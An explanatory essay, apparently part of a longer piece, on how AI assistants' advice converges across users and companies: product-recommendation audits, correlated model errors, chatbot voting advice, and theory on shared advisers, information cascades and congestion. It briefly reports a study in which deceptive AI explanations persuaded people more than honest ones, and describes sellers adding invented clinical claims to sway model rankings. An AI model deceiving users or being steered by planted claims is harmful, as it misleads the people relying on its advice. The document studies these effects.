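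Reasons make advice more persuasive, whether or not they are good. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged news headlines or trivia statements. An AI told some of them only that a statement was true or false, and told others why. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. A stated reason can help a buyer who can check it, for example by looking up a phone's battery capacity, but it may only make other buyers more certain.

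It might also help to make people judge for themselves before they see the advice. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists assess each patient first without the AI and then with it, and found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. But radiologists routinely form their own view of an X-ray. Someone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy often has no view yet, and after reading the answer can't easily work out what they would have chosen without it.

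## How alike the suggestions are

If an assistant pushed each of the 1,000 phone buyers towards a different phone, their mistakes could still largely cancel out. How much the group loses therefore depends on how alike the suggestions are. Researchers can check how similar they are by asking one assistant the same question twice, asking it on behalf of different users, or putting one question to several companies' assistants.

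Variation helps a group only if the errors vary too. In the phone example, people shared 20 of the 100 units of variance (r = 0.2), so even a huge crowd was worth only five independent judges. Suppose 8 of those 20 units change at random from one conversation to the next. Everyone then shares only 12, so r falls to 0.12 and the crowd is worth about eight judges. Competition between assistants can also lower r. If half the users switch to a second assistant with unrelated errors, the average r halves to 0.1 and the crowd is worth ten judges. If the two assistants' errors instead correlate at 0.5, the crowd is worth just under seven.

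### Asking the same question again

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited product advice as shoppers see it. They took 117 questions, typically about eight words long, that real people had typed into chatbots. They submitted each question three times to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, whose generated summaries are called AI Overviews, usually leaving two or three hours between repeats. They sent all the requests from the Netherlands in September 2026 and used logged-out chatbot sessions with no history.

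| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in products when the question is repeated | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Overlap in source websites when the question is repeated | 26% | 30% | 46% |
| Answers with a first-person preference, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers that call some product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

The overlap is the number of products that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. For two lists of five products, an overlap of 18% means about one and a half products in common, and 42% means about three. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overviews answer.

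ChatGPT was thus the least consistent of the three and the most emphatic. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, arguing for a book swayed readers far more than listing it first. A ChatGPT user may therefore get a strong push towards a phone that the next user never hears about. That is bad for anyone who wants reliable advice, but it spreads buyers across more phones.

ChatGPT and Gemini also cited mostly different websites. For the same question, they had on average 5.4% of their sites in common, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none. Their suggestions could still be alike, since two review sites can recommend the same phone. The two answers could also draw on much the same pages and cite different ones, because an answer cites only a few of the pages a search finds. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the questions through OpenAI's interface for software developers,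 each search returned about 37 pages, and the answer cited about three.

The audit covers general questions about physical products and excludes very specific requests. The researchers could record AI Overviews in only 134 of 351 searches.

### Varied lists, familiar names

The audit counted products, so replacing one iPhone with another counted as a change. Brands can vary much less. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five product categories, and repeated each request 40 times. All 240 lists of cordless drills contained DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, and only the order varied. Craftsman and Black+Decker, both large brands, never appeared. Results for cat food and cruises were similar.

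The two studies also differ in method. Malthouse and colleagues turned web search off, while the assistants in the audit could search, and search results can change from hour to hour. But part of the contrast comes from the difference between brands and products.

Lists that vary a lot can still concentrate attention on one product. Suppose an assistant names five phones each time. It always includes phone A and calls it the best, and it picks the other four at random from a pool of 20. Two such lists overlap by about 23% on average, which is between the figures for ChatGPT and Gemini, so an auditor would call the advice unstable. Yet every user reads about phone A, while only one in five reads about any given phone from the pool. If half the buyers take phone A on the assistant's advice and the rest choose at random from the five phones on their list, phone A gets 60% of sales and each of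 the other 20 phones gets 2%.

Fame only partly explains which brands end up in phone A's position. Malthouse and colleagues compared the recommendations with a standard measure of how readily consumers think of a brand. Carnival and Royal Caribbean scored highest and did well in the lists of cruises, but Disney Cruise Line also scored high and almost never appeared. For drills and hiking jackets, the models favoured expensive brands. The best predictor of a recommendation was how often people search for the brand on Google, followed by how much they discuss it online. Advertising spending added little once the researchers took these into account. The data can't show whether online attention causes the recommendations, since both could result from something else, such as a good product.

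Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested brand recognition more directly. They gave three models a choice of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same rating, price, reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But an invented brand won half the time if its rating was just 0.075 stars higher or its price about 7% lower. Across all the trials, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, and the brand name only 1.2%.

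The brand name therefore works as a tiebreaker, much like the slight initial preference for restaurant A in Banerjee's example. It hardly matters when one product is clearly better. But many phones under $400 have nearly the same rating, and a tiebreaker that favors the same brand for every user can send most users to one manufacturer. If people instead broke ties by their own vague impressions, their choices would be spread across more manufacturers.

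Sellers can exploit this. In the same experiments, adding invented clinical evidence to a product's description was worth as much as 0.17 stars. When one unknown brand added such claims, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to about 20%. When all nine did, the claims no longer distinguished them, and the real brand's share recovered to 94%.

### One model, many users

Users rarely type identical questions, and details can change the answer. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 descriptions of people who wanted a drill, such as a weekend hobbyist who learns from online videos. Adding these descriptions raised the share of lists that included Craftsman from zero to 35%. Descriptions of people who wanted a hiking jacket raised L.L.Bean's share from zero to only 5%, although many called for the kind of practical outdoor clothing it makes. When the researchers used wording from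 L.L.Bean's own marketing, its share rose to 88.5%. The models had evidently learned what L.L.Bean sells, but ordinary requests rarely led them to suggest it.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement for factual questions in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

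Their measure of variety converts a mixture of claims into the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different claims, it is:

variety = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

If an assistant names five phones equally often, the variety is 5. If it names one phone 80% of the time and the other four 5% of the time each, the variety is only 2.2, although all five still appear.

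Wright and colleagues also applied the measure to the top 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic. The pages averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more varied than the most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, at 2,621. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is about 16%.

Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, and those who read only the top two or three also see much the same thing as each other, so the comparison describes what is available to a whole population better than what one person takes in. The measure also counts false claims as variety. Encouragingly, newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Letting a model draw on search results raised its variety by about 70%, but larger models were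 less varied than smaller ones.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right because agreement on the right answer is not a problem.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
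|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but each factor added only 7 or 8 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a similar result from an older test, in which 37 models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, roughly what chance predicts, to 100%.

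Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which is why so many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. Some test questions also have a wrong official answer, and good models that give the right one all count as making the same mistake. This may partly explain why accurate models appear to err alike. The 60% also can't go straight into the averaging formula, because it isn't an error correlation and leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. It does show that a second company's model is a weaker check than an unrelated person of similar ability would be, if that person's errors were independent.

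*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions with no right answer and collected 127,918 answers. Asked for a book that would change the user's life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they answered computer science 90% of the time. Of the answers about investing $10,000 that named anything specific, 98% named an index fund.

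Collier worked alone and used the developer interfaces, without the standing instructions, memory or user history that a consumer assistant may have, so the figures may not hold for consumer assistants. Someone else's recount of the data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern. Human experts also commonly recommend index funds, so the 98% agreement may mostly reflect the same facts. Shared facts are less likely to explain the 73% agreement on the book most likely to change a stranger's life, because experts have no such consensus about it.

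Models from different companies can also lean the same way on a whole class of questions. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes research in which 11 models answered more than 7,500 questions on subjects such as cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy, using nearly 55,000 prompts. The models recommended going ahead with a plan 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new, and they responded similarly to one another. They were more likely to recommend an electric car to a user in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to one in Canada. But in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people there already buy them.

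People have this *status quo bias* too, as the experiments on defaults showed, but models may have it more strongly in some settings. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models recommended inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did, and that they tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A general preference for "no" can't explain the Waterloo result, since the models there usually said yes to existing plans.

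If every assistant underrates new options, switching assistants doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking the same assistant ten times.

### Voting advice

In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested whether chatbots match voters with suitable parties. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat descriptions of invented voters and compared the results with two established online voting guides. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% and 25%. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs exactly.

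To judge the 56%, we need to know how often the two parties should have come first. They polled at 20% and 16% (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025), but the invented voters weren't a sample of the electorate. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament. With 15 parties, the two should then have come first in only about 13% of cases, and the chatbots named them about four times as often. The 13% is approximate because Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 profiles, which doesn't fit 200 for each of 15 parties. Neighbouring parties can also suit the same voter almost equally well.

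Together, the chatbots narrowed a field of 15 parties mostly to two, but they differed a good deal in how strongly they favoured those two. One chatbot put them first in more than 80% of cases. The other three averaged roughly 48%, if each chatbot received the same profiles.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side of the political spectrum absorbed the voters near it. A chatbot that can place someone on the right but can't tell similar parties apart does best to name the largest, just as a recommender with little information does best to suggest a hit. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, so size and fame can't fully explain the pattern.

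Skewed advice can still be useful to the person who gets it. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested a language model as a voting guide for Germany. Most respondents would have voted for a party closer to their policy views if they had followed its advice. But the model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard method that picks the party closest to the voter on the issues they care about, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. Any errors that remained would mostly favour the AfD.

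### Where the sameness comes from

Companies train their models largely on the same public text. In *Algorithmic Monoculture*, a commentary on the research, elmerdata notes that sharing training data reliably makes systems' decisions more alike, while building on the same base model has had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapt it. Models trained on the same data also share its gaps. Wright and colleagues asked models in English about topics from particular countries and compared the answers with the English and local-language versions of Wikipedia. The answers matched the English version significantly better for five of eight countries, and the local-language version significantly better for none.

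After this first stage, companies fine-tune a model, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If raters at different companies like similar answers, fine-tuning will push their models in similar directions. It can also make a single model's answers less varied. Kim and colleagues cite work in which a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and fine-tuning on human ratings reduced the variety further.

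Larger models may also give less varied answers. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because they memorise more of their training text. If so, models could become more alike as they become more capable, as the results of Kim and colleagues also suggest. But GPT-5, one of the newest models Wright and colleagues tested, gave the most varied answers, so developers can evidently offset this tendency.

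The last cause is how a model turns probabilities into an answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one, with a setting called *temperature* controlling how random the pick is. At temperature T, each probability p is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose, treating a phone's name as a single word, that a model gives three phones probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%:

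| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| Phone B | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Phone C | 20% | 11% | 2% |

At a low temperature, an assistant with a mild preference for phone A suggests it to nearly everyone. If phone A's 50% came from its popularity in the training text, the assistant exaggerates that popularity.

Raising the temperature undoes this exaggeration, but it adds little variety when a model already gives one answer nearly all the probability. In the work on code that Kim and colleagues cite, changing such settings didn't restore the lost variety. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer didn't help much in Collier's experiment either, because they converged on the same second choice. According to Neely, the answers did change when the model was given a random number to choose with, or specific details about the user's situation. A shopper's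 eight-word question contains few such details, but an agent that can read its user's email and past purchases would have many more.

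## What theory predicts when many people share one adviser

When many people take the same advice, each may become more accurate while their errors become more alike. In a simple case, we can weigh these two effects using the averaging formula from the first section.

### One adviser and 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people each estimate how many months phone A will last. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 months. An assistant gives all of them the same estimate, with an error that has a standard deviation of 5 months and is unrelated to theirs. Everyone's final answer is 0.4 times their own estimate plus 0.6 times the assistant's.

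The variance of one person's error is then 0.4² × 10² + 0.6² × 5² = 16 + 9 = 25, so the typical error falls by half, from 10 months to 5. Averaging the crowd's estimates shrinks the 16 to 16/10,000 but leaves the 9, because everyone shares the assistant's error. The crowd's average typically misses by 3 months, thirty times the 0.1 months it would miss by without the assistant.

Few real crowds start out that accurate. If people's own errors correlate at 0.2, their average misses by about 4.5 months without the assistant. With it, the variance is 0.4² × 20 + 9 = 12.2, and the typical miss falls to 3.5 months. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) objects to models that compare a shared algorithm with people who err independently, because people's errors are often correlated already. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate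 those with a non-native accent.

The gain in the second case depends on the assistant's error being largely uncorrelated with the error people share. An assistant that learned from the same reviews people read may overestimate the phone's life as they do. If c is the correlation between the assistant's error and people's shared error, the crowd's variance rises by 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × √20 × 5 × c, or 10.7c. If c is above about 0.73, the crowd does worse than it would without the assistant, even though each person's typical error is still only 5.7 months. The previous section's comparisons between models don't provide an estimate of c, because c relates a model's error to people's.

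People also have a reason to lean on the assistant more than is good for the group. The weight that minimises one person's error is 0.8:

| Weight on the assistant | One person's typical error | Crowd's error, if own errors are independent | Crowd's error, if own errors correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

In the last column, the best weight for the crowd is about 0.44. A person who moves from 0.44 to 0.8 gets a better answer but makes the average slightly worse for everyone who relies on it. With independent errors and a weight of 0.6, groups of up to nine people gain from the shared assistant, and larger groups lose.

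### From one suggestion to a market share

Buyers don't average their phones. For choices like theirs, a rough estimate of how far an assistant moves a whole population is:

population shift = share who ask × share told the same option × effect of the suggestion

Suppose half of all buyers ask an assistant, and it recommends phone A to 70% of them. If the recommendation raises a buyer's chance of choosing phone A by 4 percentage points, about the rise in Google searches that followed a recommendation in the browsing data, phone A gains 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.4 points of market share. If it raises that chance by 27 points, the estimated effect of a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, phone A gains 9.5 points.

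A shift of 1.4 points means about one buyer in 70 chooses differently, too few for anyone to notice from their own experience. Yet it is much larger than chance would produce. If a million people chose independently, each with a 30% chance of choosing phone A, its share would typically vary by only 0.05 points.

The formula assumes that everyone who asks is equally suggestible, and it leaves out the effect on people who are told to buy something else. If phone A would have had 30% of the market without the assistant, and recommendations for other phones are just as persuasive, some of the 30% of users who hear about a different phone will switch away from A. In the 27-point case, this cuts the net gain from 9.5 points to about 7.7. The formula also covers only the direct effect. If later buyers see a sales ranking, the first shift in sales can cause another.

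The share who ask is also easy to overstate. If it is only 8%, as with US adults seeking information about the 2026 election, and the other figures are unchanged, the shift is between 0.2 and 1.5 points, enough to matter in a close race.

### Two firms and one algorithm

Much of the theory of shared advisers concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, who makes mistakes independently of the other firm's evaluator, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Any given candidate is worth the same to both firms.

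A small invented case shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. For a human evaluator, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, so the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. The algorithm is slightly more accurate. Each wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.46, and the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

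| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and get 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would get if both used people. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that candidate, whereas a second evaluator might have caught the mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use people.

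Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in one must be worth more on average than that ranking's runner-up, so the firm choosing second prefers an independent ranking to reusing the first firm's. Second, the firm choosing second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left.

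The kind of ranking error in the example always meets both conditions, but other kinds don't. In one standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can prefer its competitor's ranking to an independent one of equal quality.

The trap also requires an algorithm that is only slightly better than people. In the example, it exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate, a firm whose competitor uses it prefers its own evaluator, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain from sharing it. The losses are also small, at half a percent in the example and about 4% in a case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated.

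*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that with more firms and more sources of advice, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice what firms get when each chooses its own source sensibly. If at least half of the best outcome's value lies in candidates whom earlier firms would in practice have hired, the firms already have that value between them. Otherwise, more than half lies in candidates who are still available when each firm's turn comes. Any firm could get its share of that value by switching to the source it uses in the best outcome, so firms that don't want to switch must already be doing about as well.

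The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. An algorithm that is systematically biased against some candidates breaks the second assumption. The guarantee weakens as the bias grows and disappears if the bias is unlimited. Even when the guarantee holds, it allows serious losses of up to one half, so the small losses in worked cases are better evidence that the problem is usually mild.

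Hedden and Raghavan find that the harm comes from losing information, not from sharing itself. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates using separate algorithms, one ordinary shared algorithm, or one shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. The averaging algorithm did best, followed closely by the separate algorithms, and the ordinary shared algorithm did worst. An assistant that summarised hundreds of independent reviews would resemble the averaging algorithm, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could often collect all the separate judgments.

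Firms can also limit the damage themselves. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms that just follow a shared list all interview the same applicants, and total welfare improves greatly when they take into account that competitors have the list too. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) reports that more correlation between rankings makes the outcome more efficient for applicants, but can widen inequality when rankings correlate more strongly for one group than for another.

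All of these results assume that once one firm hires a candidate, the next firm can't. They could carry over to flats or restaurant tables, but two people can both buy phone A, so the hiring theorem doesn't apply to phones unless stock runs out.

### An AI signal in the queue of buyers

Phone buyers can still affect each other through what their purchases reveal. In the queue described earlier, each buyer had a private signal that was right two times in three, and in one queue in five the buyers settled on the worse phone. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI prediction that everyone sees. The paper is motivated by social media, where a platform labels a news story as probably true or false and users also see earlier users' verdicts.

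The outcome depends on whether the AI is at least as accurate as one person's private signal. If it is, the first person follows it whatever their own signal. Their choice therefore reveals nothing, and the next person is in the same position. Everyone copies the AI, right or wrong. If the AI is less accurate than one person, early buyers still use their own signals and can overturn its prediction. In the phone queue, this gives:

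| AI's accuracy | Queues that settle on the better phone |
|---|---|
| No AI | 80% |
| 65% | 76% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

An AI that is right 70% of the time is more accurate than any single buyer, yet it makes the queue's choices considerably worse, as the slightly better-informed first buyer did in the earlier example. When an AI with 65% accuracy is wrong, buyers still end up with the better phone 57% of the time, but they never do when the 70% AI is wrong. An AI improves the queue's choices only if it is right more than 80% of the time, which is the accuracy buyers reach without it.

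This result assumes that people know how accurate the AI is and weigh it accordingly. Lu and colleagues checked that assumption against data from an experiment in which people judged news stories with the help of an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average participant gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. This suggests that people's public judgments would still reflect their private impressions, though a minority trusted the AI enough to copy it at once.

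Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, studies the case where only some people consult the AI and nobody else can tell who they are. Suppose the early buyers choose phone A and later buyers start to copy them. A buyer whose assistant recommended B, and who trusts that advice more than the earlier purchases, then buys B. Only someone who had consulted the assistant would have stopped copying, so everyone now knows it recommended B.

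If the AI is more reliable than two agreeing private signals, which in the phone example means being right more than 80% of the time, the outcome is decided once its recommendation is revealed. Society is then wrong as often as the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 5% of queues end up on the worse phone, whether 1% or 90% of buyers use it. The share of users affects only how soon the others learn what the AI recommended. Wang describes this as the disappearance of the wisdom of the crowd, although a queue whose members copy each other loses most of that wisdom even without an AI.

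If an AI is less accurate than private signals, its users join the run as soon as anyone does, and what it told them never becomes public. Wrong cascades become more likely than without the AI if more than half of the buyers use it. A small number of users can make wrong cascades less likely if people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, because other buyers know that some of the agreement may come from one source. They discount it and rely on their own signals for longer.

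Between these two cases, improving the AI can make society worse off. In Wang's example, private signals are right 70% of the time and a tenth of people use the AI. When the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by nearly 4 percentage points, because people stop using their own signals to correct the AI's mistakes. The AI then has to become almost 4 points more accurate before society is as well off as it was before the jump. Wang's results assume that buyers see earlier purchases, know roughly how many people use the AI and how accurate it is, and draw the right conclusions. Buyers who treated every purchase as independent evidence would not discount agreement among people who use the same AI.

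The same difficulty arises for someone who asks several assistants. If three assistants are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. If they instead share a single answer on two fifths of questions, and answer independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is right only 88% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) found in simulated panels that correlated errors make disagreement rarer and unanimous mistakes more common. It also shows that disagreement needn't be a bad sign. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions.

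### When the adviser learns from people it has advised

These models treat the AI's accuracy as fixed. In practice, companies retrain their AIs on text people have written, and some of those people took their views from an earlier AI.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model this loop. Each person starts with one private signal and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. An AI collects a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and gives an answer back, which people mix into their own beliefs. Its answer changes from round to round:

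new answer = ρ × (old answer) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of current beliefs)

A small ρ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone ends up believing the same thing, and learning is best when that final belief gives every person's original signal equal weight.

Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and people are five times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The majority's signals should carry 67% of the weight, but without an AI they carry 76%, because members of the larger group mostly hear each other. Now suppose there is an AI that learns from the two groups in proportion to their size, and that the minority gives it a weight of 0.6 and the majority a weight of 0.05. The majority's share rises to 79% if the AI keeps a tenth of its old answer in each round, and falls to 72% if it keeps nine tenths.

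The quick AI reflects what people believe now, which the majority already dominates, and spreads it to the minority. The slow one still reflects what people believed before they influenced each other. But a quick AI isn't always harmful. If both groups give it a weight of 0.2, it also lowers the majority's share to 72%.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, above a certain speed of updating, essentially no choice of training weights improves learning for every plausible degree of segregation and every pattern of reliance on the AI. Below that speed, some choices do. They also show that an AI makes learning worse if both groups rely on it equally and its training gives the majority too much weight (more than 80% in this example). The harm then grows as the groups become more separate.

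Slow updating looks good in this model largely because nobody receives new evidence after the start. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour occasionally changes, so old answers go out of date. In that simulation, an AI that updates too rarely lowers the share of agents who know the best behaviour, and lowers it more when the world changes faster.

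Their main question comes from a puzzle that Alan Rogers described in 1988. Agents can work out the best behaviour for themselves, which takes effort and succeeds about two times in three, or copy someone else without that effort. Those who get it right are more likely to survive, and new agents inherit the survivors' way of learning. In the long run, about 58% of agents know the best behaviour whether or not copying is possible, which is puzzling because effortless copying seems certain to help.

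Copying works better than learning independently while most people are still learning for themselves, so copiers become more common. As they do, more of them copy someone whose knowledge is out of date, until copying works no better than learning for oneself. How well independent learners do doesn't depend on the number of copiers, so when the two strategies do equally well, the average result must equal what everyone would get by learning independently. When Collins and colleagues added an AI that matches the population's average knowledge and that anyone can copy for free, the average result didn't change.

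Blocking access to the AI whenever it was a worse option than learning for oneself reduced reliance on it but did not raise the average. The average did rise when agents consulted the AI, judged its answer, and worked out their own if it was bad. It also rose when the AI could easily and reliably make its own discoveries, but fell when the AI often drew wrong conclusions. The original paradox depends on people switching freely to whatever works best and on knowledge going out of date. In a field where old answers stay correct, copying does not have this drawback.

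In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how good personal advice can erode general knowledge. When someone studies investing to decide about their own savings, they also add a little to what everyone knows about investing. A very good personal adviser makes the studying unnecessary, so that public contribution disappears too. If people's effort responds strongly enough to good advice, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero even though the personal advice remains excellent. Welfare is highest at some intermediate accuracy. The fall to zero depends on human effort being the only source of new general knowledge. When the AI can generate some itself, the decline stops at a positive level.

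A shared adviser can also stop a group from learning about neglected options. If the first few buyers of phone B happen to get faulty ones, an assistant that always recommends what looks best on the evidence so far will stop suggesting B, and no new evidence about it will arrive. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 successive choices between two options and found that separate groups, each with its own records, were more likely to reveal the better option than one group that shared everything. They regard this as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. But a little randomness, varied tastes, or a few people who ignore the advice can lead to enough exploration. ChatGPT's inconsistent product lists may cause some exploration by accident.

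Habits of checking an AI's answers can also spread through a population. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or verify it. When they learned from each other's results, their trust in the AI converged, but they accepted wrong answers about as often as before. When seeing others skip verification made skipping it more attractive, the paper's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The assumption that people see whether others verify fits an office better than private conversations with a chatbot.

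### When choices get in each other's way

Advice can do harm by being wrong or by hiding what people know, but it can also do harm when it is right for each person who receives it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 20 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for every driver on it, and road B always takes 30 minutes. Road A is faster when it is empty. If an assistant tells all 1,000 drivers this and they all take road A, the trip takes 40 minutes.

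If drivers learned from experience instead, 500 would use each road, both would take 30 minutes, and nobody would gain by switching. The advice does less damage when only some drivers follow it. If half the drivers ask, all of those are told "road A", and the advice raises the share of them choosing it by 27 percentage points, then 635 drivers take road A and need about 33 minutes.

An assistant that knows how many people it is advising could do better by giving different drivers different answers. The average journey is shortest, at 28.75 minutes, with 250 drivers on road A and 750 on road B. But road A would then take 25 minutes, so the drivers on B would want to switch. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes the correlated equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which nobody has a reason to depart from the recommendation they receive. In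 this example, no set of recommendations that meets this condition brings the average below 30 minutes. A shared adviser can prevent the jam, but it can reach the best outcome only if some drivers accept the slower road.

Crowding also affects school applications. In New York City, eighth-graders rank their choices from more than 900 high school programmes, and a central system assigns places. The city rates each applicant's chance of admission to each programme, and "High" means at least 99%. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen if the city recommended to each student every nearby, high-performing programme where their chance was "High". As more students took the advice, acceptance rates fell steeply, because the estimates assumed that nobody else would change their application. Students with the fewest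 good programmes nearby suffered most.

Chiang and colleagues therefore limited how many students received a recommendation for each programme. They set the limits so that, in simulation, at least 80% of students with a "High" chance would still get in. In a randomised trial during the 2025–26 admissions round, 16.4% of the 444 students who received recommendations applied to a recommended programme. Among 822 students who received none, 10.5% applied to a programme the system would have recommended. None of the students with recommendations was rejected by a recommended programme. But a trial with 444 students probably wouldn't have caused much crowding even without the limits, so the evidence for the limits comes mainly from the simulations.

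Prices and capacity limits can partly reduce crowding without any planning. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language models choose the carriers. On the first day, the models' choices are extremely similar. Whether they stay similar depends on how prices, capacities and ratings respond, not on the models. This suggests that crowding should be worst where nothing adjusts, as on a free road or in a school with a fixed number of places. The paper also cites an experiment in which human players learned to choose differently from each other when that benefited them, while language models kept choosing alike.

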